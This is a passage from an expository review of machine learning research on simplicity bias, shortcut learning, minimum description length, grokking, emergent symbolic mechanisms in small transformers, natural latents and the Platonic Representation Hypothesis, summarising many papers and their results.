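*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of trained networks to find simple functions before complex ones. Researchers at first mostly saw it as helpful, since it might explain why networks that could memorize their training data still generalize. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) drew attention to the harm it can do in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They counted a feature as simpler if the boundary needed to separate the classes with that feature alone had fewer straight pieces.

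In one dataset from Shah and colleagues, each image consists of a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. A 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four kinds of image network learned to classify these images perfectly, but all used only the digit. They did no better than chance when the digits were replaced at random, and their outputs hardly changed when the vehicles were replaced. Yet one of the same architectures reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles to learn from.

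Minimum description length (MDL) also favors the shorter rule, which uses only the digit, however much data there is, because the vehicle adds nothing to the prediction once a network uses the digit.

Shah and colleagues also trained networks on a synthetic dataset in which one simple feature allowed 95% accuracy and many complex features each allowed 100%. The networks still relied entirely on the simple feature and got about 95% of the test cases right. After they removed the simple feature, the same networks reached 100% with the same number of training examples. Simplicity bias can therefore lower accuracy even on the training distribution.

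This need not contradict MDL, because a dataset can be large enough for a network to learn a complex feature when no simple one is available, yet too small to justify replacing a simple one. Here the simple feature is uninformative in 10% of cases, which adds an average of 0.1 bits per example to the description. If the complex rule took 10,000 more bits to state, it would take 100,000 examples to make up the difference. Memorization is another possible explanation. Training accuracy was above 98%, so the networks had memorized most of the exceptions, which left little training error to push them toward the complex features.

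Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same thing happens widely outside their datasets. They tried several training settings and none solved the problem, but they acknowledge that this does not rule out a solution. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because there was no general definition of a feature. The paper gives a rigorous definition and establishes the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can be harmful even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, if some groups of examples are more complex for the model than others.

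### Hiding the shortcut from the learner

If a shortcut has a shorter description than the true rule, one remedy is to remove the shortcut from the input. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, using small language models that evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1). Only the last digit of each result is kept, so doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 6 (the last digit of 16), and adding 1 gives 7.

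A *chain-of-thought* model writes all the steps in one growing text and can use any part of it. A *recursive* model starts a new text for each subproblem and passes back only the answer. When the recursive model does the addition in this example, it has the 6 and the 1 but not the steps that led to the 6.

On the training distribution, the extra text should do little harm. Yang, Li and colleagues prove that a chain-of-thought model can carry out the recursive model's rule with only a constant-factor increase in size. A standard result then limits the error of the shortest rule that fits n independent training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate is at most

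(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n,

where K is the length of the true rule in bits. For a rule of 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples, the limit is 0.7% with 95% confidence. The reason is that a rule with a high error rate is unlikely to fit every example by luck, and there are too few short rules for one of them to be likely to do so.

The shortest rule that fits the training examples may not be the intended one. Yang, Li and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that fits all the training examples and is shorter than the intended rule. The result puts an even tighter limit on a shortcut's error, but only for examples from the training distribution. Their example is recognizing strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. Among strings of up to four digits, only 01 and 0011 match this pattern. A rule that lists those two strings fits all examples of that length and may be shorter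 than the general rule, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

They also prove that some shortcuts can always be detected from the model's predictions on training cases. Suppose a chain-of-thought model's rule is shorter than the shortest rule that fits the training data using only the current subproblem. Then, in at least one training case, the model makes the right prediction when given the full text and a different one when given only the subproblem. Otherwise its rule would also fit the training data using subproblems alone, which is impossible because it is shorter than the shortest rule that does.

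The recursive and chain-of-thought models used the same six-layer network and trained on the same expressions. With enough data, both were almost perfect on new expressions from the training distribution. Yang, Li and colleagues then trained them on calculations of up to 595 tokens and tested them on longer ones. On calculations between 1.5 and 2 times that length, the recursive model was right 99.6% of the time and the chain-of-thought model 14.2%. This difference is not clear evidence of a shortcut, because the networks learned a separate vector for each position in the text, and the chain-of-thought model had no training on the later positions in the longer texts.

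The tests with planted shortcuts are more convincing. In one, the expression was add(square(square(Z)), Y), and the researchers chose Y so that the final answer always equalled the value of Z. If Z comes to 3, squaring it twice gives 1 (the last digit of 81), and adding Y = 2 brings the total back to 3. The chain-of-thought model could therefore copy the 3 from earlier in the text, but the recursive model had only the 1 and the 2 at the addition step.

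When the researchers then chose Y independently, the copied value was usually wrong. With Y = 5, for example, the correct answer is 6. The chain-of-thought model was right only 7.0% of the time and gave the value of Z in 92.7% of cases. The recursive model was right 87.3% of the time.

Across six such shortcuts, the chain-of-thought model's accuracy was at least 99.7% on the training distribution but fell to between 0.3% and 14.7% when the shortcut stopped working. On those tests, the recursive model's accuracy was between 86.0% and 99.7%. The subexpressions generally came from the same distribution as in training, so unfamiliar lengths are unlikely to explain the chain-of-thought model's drop in accuracy.

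Isolation worked because the researchers had placed the shortcuts outside the current subproblem. In some variants, the value passed to the addition step still identified Z uniquely, so the recursive model could learn the shortcut too. Yang, Li and colleagues left these variants out of the comparison. Their guarantee also covers only subproblems that appeared in training.

The method also requires knowing in advance which information a correct answer needs. The structure of an arithmetic expression provides this. For the birds, the equivalent would be to crop out the scenery, but someone would first have to decide that the scenery is irrelevant.

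### Whether the shortest description is the true one

The argument from Occam's razor is that the rule that gives the shortest total description of the data is the true one, so a learner that compresses well has probably found it. This argument requires further assumptions about the data, the coding language and the environments.

The data must include enough cases where the true rule and its rivals make different predictions. Varied data make a shortcut less accurate, so it takes fewer examples to rule it out.

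Work on *epiplexity* offers some support for the idea that richer data lead to more transferable learning. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines epiplexity as the structural information that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data and reports that it correlates with out-of-distribution generalization. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses the measure to select or generate training data and finds that higher epiplexity predicts better performance on later tasks.

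These findings are compatible with MDL because MDL compares models of the same dataset, while epiplexity compares datasets. But learning more structure is not always better, since a bank of watermarks is also structure that a network can learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* cautions that its measure does not guarantee generalization to any specific task.

The true rule must also be short in the learner's coding language. In any usable code, the sum of 2^(−length) over all the rules can be at most 1, so choosing a code amounts to choosing prior probabilities, where a rule with a k-bit description has a prior of 2^(−k). Anyone can design a code in which "detect water" takes a single bit, as long as every other rule becomes one bit longer. The length of a rule's shortest description can differ only by a limited amount between two general-purpose programming languages, because a translator from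 one to the other has a fixed length. However, that translator could easily be longer than the 900 bits separating the shortcut from the robust rule in the invented example.

For a neural network, the coding language consists of the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure. Assuming that the true rule has the shortest description therefore means assuming that it is easy for this particular network to learn, and there is no general reason why the shape of a bird should be easier to learn than the colour of water. The choice of language matters less as the data grow, because the savings on each example add up and eventually exceed any fixed difference in description length.

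Even with unlimited data, though, MDL selects the most accurate model of the training distribution. That model is the robust rule only if environment-specific cues don't improve the rule's predictions, and in scenario B they improve them by 0.61 bits per label. The watermark model matches the probabilities in the two training environments but would fail in a third. If each watermark had appeared only once, memorizing them would not have helped, and shape would have remained the best available predictor.

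The MDL objective adds up the bits from all the environments, so a rule that works equally well in each can score worse than one with a better average. Selecting the stable rule requires a criterion that compares environments, and therefore some information about which environment each example came from.

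## How varied training data lead networks from shortcuts to rules

According to the minimum description length (MDL) principle, a network should give up a shortcut once encoding the data with it takes more bits than encoding the data with the rule. More data or more varied data can increase the number of bits the shortcut needs. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested the effect of variety on small networks that could solve a task either by applying an abstract rule or by recognizing particular tokens. They looked for the rule both inside the networks and in their answers.

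### The task and the circuit that solves it

Each prompt has five tokens. The first three follow one of two patterns. In ABA the third token repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. The last two tokens begin a new example, which the network must complete with the same pattern. After "cup sky cup fox pen" the answer is "fox", and after "cup sky sky fox pen" it is "pen". Li and Webb used arbitrary tokens and drew four at random for every prompt, so in the unbiased version no single token reveals the pattern.

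Li and Webb's main networks have the architecture of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer *transformer* with roughly 90 million parameters. Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, use components called attention heads to move information between positions in a text. In the trained networks, three heads in an early layer link the third token to the earlier token that matches it. The output of these heads depends on the pattern and very little on which tokens form it, so "cup sky cup" and "hat bee hat" produce similar vectors. To rule out an effect of the third token, Li and Webb compared examples that end in the same token, such as "cup sky cup" and "sky cup cup".

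These are *symbol abstraction heads*, which *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) had already reported in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The small networks then apply the pattern in their own way. Early layers store the last two tokens in separate directions according to their roles. Later layers rotate these directions, depending on the pattern, so that the correct token lies where the network reads its answer.

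To find out whether the network uses this representation of the pattern, Li and Webb changed it and checked the answer. They averaged the vectors at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and separately over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. Then they took a new ABA prompt and, at the third token in every layer, subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB average. The prompt's tokens stayed the same, but if the network represents the pattern separately from the tokens, it should now complete "cup sky cup fox pen" with "pen".

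The *flip rate* is the share of prompts on which the altered network gives the answer that the other pattern requires. A high flip rate is strong evidence that the network uses a general representation of the pattern. A low flip rate is weaker evidence that the network has no such representation, because it could store the pattern at another position or in a form that the averages don't capture.

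### Four kinds of variety

| What Li and Webb varied | Least variety | Flip rate | Most variety | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different training prompts | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | 100% | Near 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

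Networks with very few training prompts memorized them and failed on new ones, which any ordinary test would reveal. Tying tokens to roles caused a failure that was harder to detect. In the fully biased data, half the tokens appeared only as A and the other half only as B, so the third token alone was enough to identify the pattern. At every level of bias, including 100%, the networks scored near ceiling on new prompts from the training distribution, so a network with a flip rate near 0% did as well on that test as one with a flip rate of 98%.

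Bias was not the only cause, because networks trained with 100 unbiased tokens and two patterns also did well on new prompts while their flip rate was only 5%. Li and Webb attribute this to a solution based on token statistics but do not work out what it was. The networks may have stored a list of examples. A vocabulary of 100 tokens allows only 19,800 different three-token examples, so each appears about 100 times in 2 million training prompts. A new prompt then combines a familiar example with two new tokens. With 500 tokens there are about 500,000 examples, and with 10,000 there are 200 million, most of which never occur in training.

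The ten patterns are five tokens long instead of three, and some contain three different tokens, which raises the number of possible examples to about 3 million. The rise from 5% to 95% may therefore come partly from having more examples rather than more patterns.

### Reversing the roles

Li and Webb also tested the biased networks after swapping the two groups, so that tokens that had appeared only as A now appeared only as B and vice versa. Fully biased networks with 100 tokens failed this test, but networks with a larger vocabulary passed it at every level of bias.

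In MDL terms, vocabulary size may matter because a network that uses the groups as a shortcut has to learn each token's group, which takes about one bit per token. That comes to about 100 bits for 100 tokens and 10,000 bits for 10,000, while the rule about repetition stays the same length.

It is less clear how fully biased networks can pass the reversed-role test with a flip rate near 0%. The two results may come from different networks. Li and Webb do not state the vocabulary size used for the flip rates in the bias experiment, but their training curves for the same manipulation come from networks with 100 tokens, in which the flip rate and the reversed-role score fall together. However, if the flip rates also come from networks with 100 tokens, the 98% flip rate for unbiased data is hard to reconcile with the 5% in the vocabulary experiment, unless Li and Webb measured the 98% later in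 training.

The intervention may also work poorly on biased networks. In fully biased data, the third token comes from one group in ABA prompts and from the other in ABB prompts. The difference between the two averages then reflects both the pattern and the token's group, so the effect of adding it to a reversed prompt may depend little on the rule.

A network could even pass the reversed-role test without detecting repetition. Suppose that in training, animals appear only as A and colours only as B. The table compares two shortcuts. The first outputs the fourth token if the third is an animal and the fifth if it is a colour. The second outputs whichever of the last two tokens belongs to the same group as the third.

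| Prompt | Correct answer | Shortcut by position | Shortcut by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, ABA: cat red cat dog blue | dog | dog | dog |
| Training, ABB: cat red red dog blue | blue | blue | blue |
| Reversed, ABA: red cat red blue dog | blue | dog | blue |
| Reversed, ABB: red cat cat blue dog | dog | blue | dog |

The group shortcut is right every time, and the intervention would also fail to flip its answers. On the reversed ABA prompt, for example, adding the ABB average would make "red" even more like a colour, and the answer would still be "blue". A network should be less likely to learn this shortcut as the vocabulary grows, because it would have to learn the group of every token. The reversed-role test cannot rule the shortcut out, but prompts with all their tokens from one group could.

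### Networks without attention

Li and Webb found a flip rate of 100% in all five runs of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with a vocabulary of 10,000, even though an MLP has no attention heads to compare tokens. It is a plain network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Its flip rate fell as bias increased, as the transformer's did. It failed the reversed-role test with a small vocabulary and high bias, and passed with a large vocabulary. It needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Transformers that lacked one of three features thought to help with symbols also had flip rates of 90% to 100%.

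Li and Webb conclude that data diversity matters more than architecture for whether these mechanisms emerge. They found similar results on a second task, in which a network reads "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and has to answer "tall". Full bias lowered the flip rate there from 100% to 44%, and an MLP again reached 100%. How the MLPs carry out either task is still unknown.

However, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) prove in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* that classical MLPs cannot apply patterns like these to symbols that never appeared in training, no matter how much data they have. Such an MLP has separate weights for each symbol at each position, so it cannot learn from other symbols that an unfamiliar symbol in one position is the same as that symbol in another. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also prove that transformers can learn to classify patterns of unfamiliar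 symbols if the training data are large and varied enough. The proof about MLPs may not apply exactly to Li and Webb's, which shares each token's vector between positions. But Li and Webb tested it only on new combinations of familiar tokens, so architecture could still matter for entirely new symbols.

### Generalizing long after fitting the data

With small vocabularies, the networks eventually developed the general mechanism. In a 12-layer network with 50 tokens, the flip rate was 0% when accuracy first levelled off, and it rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. A two-layer network with about half a million parameters took longer to become accurate, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. Li and Webb suggest it was too small for the statistical solution.

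The delay resembles *grokking*, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in networks trained on small algorithmic tasks. A common example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. A network first gets all its training sums right but nearly all other sums wrong, and begins to get the others right only after much more training. Nanda and colleagues examined such a network in 2023 and found that it had learned to add using sines and cosines of a few frequencies. This mechanism developed gradually, well before test accuracy suddenly jumped.

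Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the delay to competition between two circuits, or internal mechanisms. One memorizes the training answers and the other computes them by a general method. Once all the training answers are right, a network can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger weights. *Weight decay*, a common addition to training, penalizes large weights. Together these pressures favour the circuit that produces more confidence from smaller weights, which the paper calls more efficient.

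The network learns the memorizing circuit first because it is quicker to learn. But this circuit becomes less efficient with each example added to the training set, while the general circuit needs no change. Above a critical dataset size, the general circuit is more efficient, and training gradually shifts weight to it. The argument has the same form as the MDL crossover, with the size of the weights in place of the number of bits.

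Varma and colleagues used this account to predict two effects that nobody had reported. A network that has already generalized should go back to memorizing if it is then trained on a dataset well below the critical size. Near the critical size, a network should generalize late and only partially. Their experiments confirmed both predictions, and in one example of partial generalization the test accuracy was 83%. A learned abstraction can therefore disappear if later training no longer favours it.

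### Whether smaller weights are the reason

Several later results support a role for weight decay. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that training with very weak weight decay has two phases under fairly general conditions. The network first fits the data quickly, then slowly moves toward smaller weights while fitting the data equally well. The weaker the weight decay, the later the second phase begins. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) varied the strength of weight decay, with ten runs at each setting. All runs generalized at strengths from 0.1 to 1, after an average of 12,700 steps at 0.1 and 2,100 at 1. None generalized at 0.01 or below, or at 5, where the penalty was too strong for the networks to learn.

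In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on modular addition while holding the overall size of the weights fixed. The networks generalized at every weight size in the main range they tested, but the time they took grew exponentially with that size. The effect changed when the network included a normalization step that removes the influence of overall weight size.

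Other experiments show that networks can grok without their weights shrinking. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained without weight decay often get stuck because of rounding errors. After fitting the data, these networks mostly become more confident in their answers. Eventually the scores for the correct answers are so much higher than the rest that the computer rounds the gap between the predicted probability and 1 to zero, and the networks stop learning. When Prieto and colleagues changed how the networks turn scores into probabilities to avoid this, the networks grokked without weight decay, and their weights grew substantially.

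Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, replaced weight decay with penalties that favour other properties, such as having few nonzero weights. Networks trained this way also grokked, often while the usual measure of weight size increased. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) attributes grokking to the effective learning rate, which depends on the size of training updates relative to the weights. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which the delay can persist without weight decay.

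Small weights are thus one route to a general solution, but probably not the only one. Notsawo and colleagues argue more broadly that a network can grok if training favours some property that a generalizing solution has. This fits Li and Webb's results better, because they used no weight decay, although they did use dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. In their experiments, unlike in ordinary grokking, accuracy on new prompts was already high before the flip rate rose, so the test score alone would not have revealed the change.

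Efficiency does not guarantee that a network learns the intended rule either, since a shortcut can also be efficient. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, extend the weight-size account to shortcuts, assuming that shortcuts need larger weights. They trained networks on photographs with coloured borders that matched the label to varying degrees, then removed the borders. Accuracy was 78% when the border had matched half the time and 10%, or chance, when it had always matched. Stronger weight decay did not help the networks stop using the border. Accuracy without borders was 58–69% at the weakest settings and 26–44% at the strongest. On photographs of birds, the networks did not switch from using the background to using the bird. The paper also contradicts its own assumption, arguing at one point that networks learn the shortcut first because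 it needs *smaller* weights. It is therefore weak support for the idea that continued training will replace a shortcut with a concept.

### Variety can also teach the wrong rule

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. The English rule is to move the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" All the training questions fit both rules, and every network got 100% on new questions of the same kind.

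The rule the networks learned depended on other sentences in the training data, which they only had to copy. Some of these had a clause in the middle that separated the subject from its verb. Without such sentences, none of the 50 training runs produced the correct rule. When all the sentences to copy had such a clause, most runs did.

Qin and colleagues then varied the number of sentence structures. Networks trained on fewer than five memorized how to handle those structures. With 5 to 20, accuracy on questions that distinguish the rules fluctuated during training. With 50 or more, the networks reliably settled on the correct rule. But when 99% of the sentences to copy had no interrupting clause, more variety in the remaining 1% made the networks settle on the wrong rule. Qin and colleagues conclude that diversity leads networks to a general rule, while the complexity of the data determines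 which one.

Variety in Li and Webb's data helped because it made the tokens poor predictors of the pattern. Adding a thousand species of water bird to the bird photographs would also increase variety, but if all of them were photographed over water, the water would predict the label just as well as before.

### How far this applies to large language models

Llama 3, a large language model, developed symbol abstraction heads through ordinary training. Yang, Campbell and colleagues gave it two complete examples of ABA or ABB and the start of a third, using random tokens from its vocabulary, and it completed the third correctly 95% of the time. The symbol abstraction heads identify the roles, a second group of heads predicts which role comes next, and a third group retrieves the matching token. Li and Webb's networks reproduced only the first of these stages. Yang, Campbell and colleagues studied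 a model that was already trained, so their results do not show that varied data caused the heads to form.

Language models trained on natural text show some evidence of similar delays. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tested models of 35 to 130 million parameters on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They separated pairs whose key phrase had occurred word for word in the training text from pairs whose phrase had not. In five of the six sets of sentences that met their criteria, the models reached 80% accuracy on the first group before the second. Randomly dividing the pairs into groups of the same sizes rarely produced such a delay. But phrases that occur in the training text also tend to contain more common words, which could make them easier. A model could also learn the grammatical rule early but apply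 it less reliably to rare words.

Model size makes it hard to extrapolate from the small experiments to large language models. Li and Webb's larger network used the statistical solution for longer than the tiny one, and large language models have far more capacity for such solutions. But they also train on far more varied data, which should favour general rules, and they usually receive further training afterwards. Nobody knows the combined effect of these differences.

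Natural text also combines two conditions that had opposite effects in Li and Webb's experiments. Its vocabulary is large, but many words strongly favour one role. For example, "Paris" usually names a place, and "ate" is nearly always a verb. The small networks most relevant to natural text are therefore those with a large vocabulary and biased tokens. They passed the reversed-role test, but it remains unclear whether they used the general mechanism that the flip rate measures.

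## Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

Varied training data can lead a network from a shortcut to a general rule, but a second network might learn a different rule, or build the same rule from different concepts. The colour research makes this plausible, because very different sets of colour categories can be almost equally efficient. Theorists have looked for conditions under which two learners that make the same predictions must share a concept, while experimenters have measured how similarly existing networks arrange the same inputs.

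### When one learner's concept determines another's

A *latent variable* is a quantity, such as the bias of a coin, that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. Two models can make identical predictions with different latent variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one learner, Alice, can be sure that her latent is a function of the latent used by another learner, Bob. If it is, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can in principle work out the value of Alice's.

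They assume that Alice and Bob divide their observations into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probabilities to them. A latent Λ is *natural* over the two parts if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything that the parts have in common.
- Redundancy: each part alone is enough to determine Λ, so H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) are both zero.

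The temperature of a gas at equilibrium can be closely estimated from a small region anywhere in the container. Once the temperature is known, the exact motion of the molecules in one region gives almost no further information about the motion of molecules in a distant region.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's latent mediates, Bob's latent determines Alice's. Alice's latent can be recovered from either part of the data, so it is information the parts share, and Bob's latent determines everything they share. If both latents are natural, meaning that each is redundant and mediates, then each determines the other, and they differ only in how Alice and Bob label the values.

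Redundancy is also necessary if Alice wants a guarantee that covers every latent Bob might use. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because knowing X₁ leaves nothing about it uncertain, which makes the parts independent given X₁. He could also use X₂. Alice's latent is therefore guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if it is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone.

The theorem tolerates some error. Suppose that ε_med bits of mutual information remain between the parts when Bob's latent is known, and that each part leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent. Bob's latent then leaves at most

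ε_med + 2ε_red

bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

### A coin with an unknown bias

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin whose bias, its chance of heads, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 2,000 times, and the two parts are the first batch of 1,000 flips and the second. Bob's latent is the bias. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. Alice's latent is whether the first batch contains more heads or more tails.

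The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first. The exceptions are coins with a bias close to 1/2. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so roughly 6% of coins are doubtful, and each of those adds up to 1 bit of uncertainty. The exact average is 0.058 bits. The theorem therefore guarantees that Bob's latent leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. (The actual figure is about 0.04.)

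Alice's latent, the majority, translates well but accounts for only 0.94 of the about 3.9 bits of information that the two batches share. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 90% of the time both have a majority of heads, so the majority does not distinguish them. The exact bias accounts for all the shared information but translates poorly, because no batch of 1,000 flips can determine its fifth decimal place.

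A compromise would be to record only which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains the bias. Each batch then leaves about 0.3 of the original 3.3 bits of uncertainty about which tenth it is, and about 1 bit of dependence between the batches remains. Narrower ranges would reduce the dependence but raise the uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias of a die to be an approximate natural latent over the two halves of 1,000 rolls, but these figures for the coin suggest the approximation is rough.

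The result is much clearer if the coin comes from a bag with only two types, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. Either batch of flips then identifies the type with near certainty, and the flips are independent given the type. Learners may therefore agree more easily on sharply distinct kinds than on where to divide a continuum, such as the one from green to blue.

Redundancy also depends on the choice of parts. A single flip gives very little information about either coin, so neither latent is redundant over individual flips. A latent becomes nearly redundant only when each part contains many flips.

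### What the theorem leaves open

A natural latent may not exist. An exact one requires some feature of X₁ that always equals some feature of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ must be independent given that feature. Many pairs of observations have no such feature, and in those cases Alice cannot use the theorem to guarantee a translation.

The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions about the two parts, whereas trained networks differ in their data and errors. Even if Bob's latent determines Alice's, computing hers from his could be very hard. The theorem also doesn't imply that a trained network represents a natural latent in any of its layers. Wentworth and Lorell suggest, as an intuition, that a system with limited capacity should tend to use a natural latent because it is the smallest variable that accounts for what the parts share. The reasoning behind the Information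 Bottleneck is similar.

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumption of identical predictions. A *transducer* is a system with hidden states that receives an input at each step, produces an output and moves to a new state. One example alternates between outputting 0 and 1 while the input is "continue", and pauses for a step when the input is "stay". This requires only two states. A four-state version can behave identically, and merging its duplicate states gives the two-state version.

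If every transducer with a given behaviour could be simplified to the same smallest version, learners of that behaviour would have a common core. Earlier work showed that for ordinary transducers, which can change state at random, a unique smallest version need not exist. Cifuentes shows that this remains true even when the simplification allows small errors.

Two restricted types of transducer do have a unique smallest version. In a *linear* transducer, the state is a vector, and the numbers that act as probabilities can be negative. In a *predictive* transducer, the current state, the input and the output together determine the next state. Cifuentes proves that if several linear transducers behave nearly alike and each is as small as possible, they all map onto one common transducer. The error in this mapping is at most proportional to the difference in behaviour, provided that the difference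 is small and the common transducer needs only finitely many dimensions. A similar result holds for predictive transducers under mild further assumptions.

These results apply to neural networks only if the networks contain such structures. Cifuentes cites experiments that found partial evidence of predictive structures but knows of none that found linear ones. A network with spare capacity also has no obvious need to use the smallest version.

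### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their objectives and whether they train on images or text. They name it after Plato's allegory of prisoners who know the world only from shadows on a cave wall. Images and text correspond to the shadows. They give three reasons to expect convergence:

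- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options.
- Larger networks can represent more functions and are therefore more likely to come close to the best one, if there is one.
- Simplicity bias leads networks to choose the simpler of the representations that fit the data, and Huh and colleagues expect this bias to be stronger in larger networks.

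They also prove convergence in an idealized world of separate events. A learner receives pairs of observations and has to tell whether the two occurred close together in time. Its best strategy is to give observations a and b vectors whose inner product equals, up to a constant,

log [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))],

which is called their *pointwise mutual information*. This is high if a and b occur together more often than chance would predict. In the idealized world, every event has exactly one image and one description, so images and descriptions have the same probabilities of occurring together. A learner with only images and a learner with only text therefore arrive at the same table of similarities.

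Real images and descriptions do not correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues give the examples of a total solar eclipse, which words may not fully convey, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to photograph. They suggest that the information images and text share limits how similar their representations can become. In one of their tests, longer captions made the two representations more alike.

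Colour is a small example of convergence. Huh and colleagues derived one set of distances between colours from how often the colours occur together in photographs, and another from language models trained on text. Both sets roughly matched the distances in CIELAB, a colour space based on human perception.

In a broader test, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models. Models that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. Better language models were more similar to the vision models, but the highest similarity score was 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether that is high or low.

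### Two measures of similarity

The 0.16 is a *mutual nearest neighbours* score. For each image and its caption, the researchers find the k items whose vectors are closest in each model. The score is the average fraction of these neighbours that the models share, so 0.16 with k = 10 means that they share 1.6 of 10 neighbours on average. Unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average for n items, or about 0.01 when n = 1,024.

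*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the whole pattern of similarities between items in two models. For each model, it makes a table of the inner products between the vectors for every pair of items. It then centres the tables to remove the effect of where the average vector lies, treats each table as one long list of numbers, and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. A score of 1 means the centred tables are the same up to scale.

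The two measures can disagree. Suppose two models place six words along a line as follows.

| | Robin | Sparrow | Chair | Stool | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Second model | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Each word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 is 1, the maximum. CKA is only 0.25, because birds are closer to furniture than to fruit in the first model, but closer to fruit in the second.

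### Correcting for the size of the networks

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that larger networks can look more similar for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One reason is width, the number of dimensions in a layer's vectors. With many dimensions and few inputs, even unrelated vectors get a high CKA. For example, two independent sets of random vectors with as many dimensions as inputs score about 0.5. Width does not affect the mutual nearest-neighbour score expected by chance, which depends only on k and the number of inputs.

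Depth can also inflate measured similarity, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304. The highest of 2,304 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144, even if all the scores reflect chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the highest score. After many shuffles, they set a threshold τ that chance exceeds only 5% of the time. For a score s with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

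(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below the threshold. A score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 images and captions. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They found no alignment when they used a version of CKA that is sensitive only to small distances. They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and call this the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*. It is a weaker form of the Platonic one, because networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

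A correlation of 0.45 is lower than 0.86 but not obviously zero, so whether the global trend "largely disappears", as they put it, depends on how much weight one gives the remaining correlation.

### How fine the agreement is

An image's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 Wikipedia images may not be very similar to it. If the collection contains only a few cars, they can be a car's nearest neighbours in both a vision model and a language model simply because nothing else is closer. With a million images, the nearest neighbours might be cars in the same pose for the vision model and captions about the same make for the language model.

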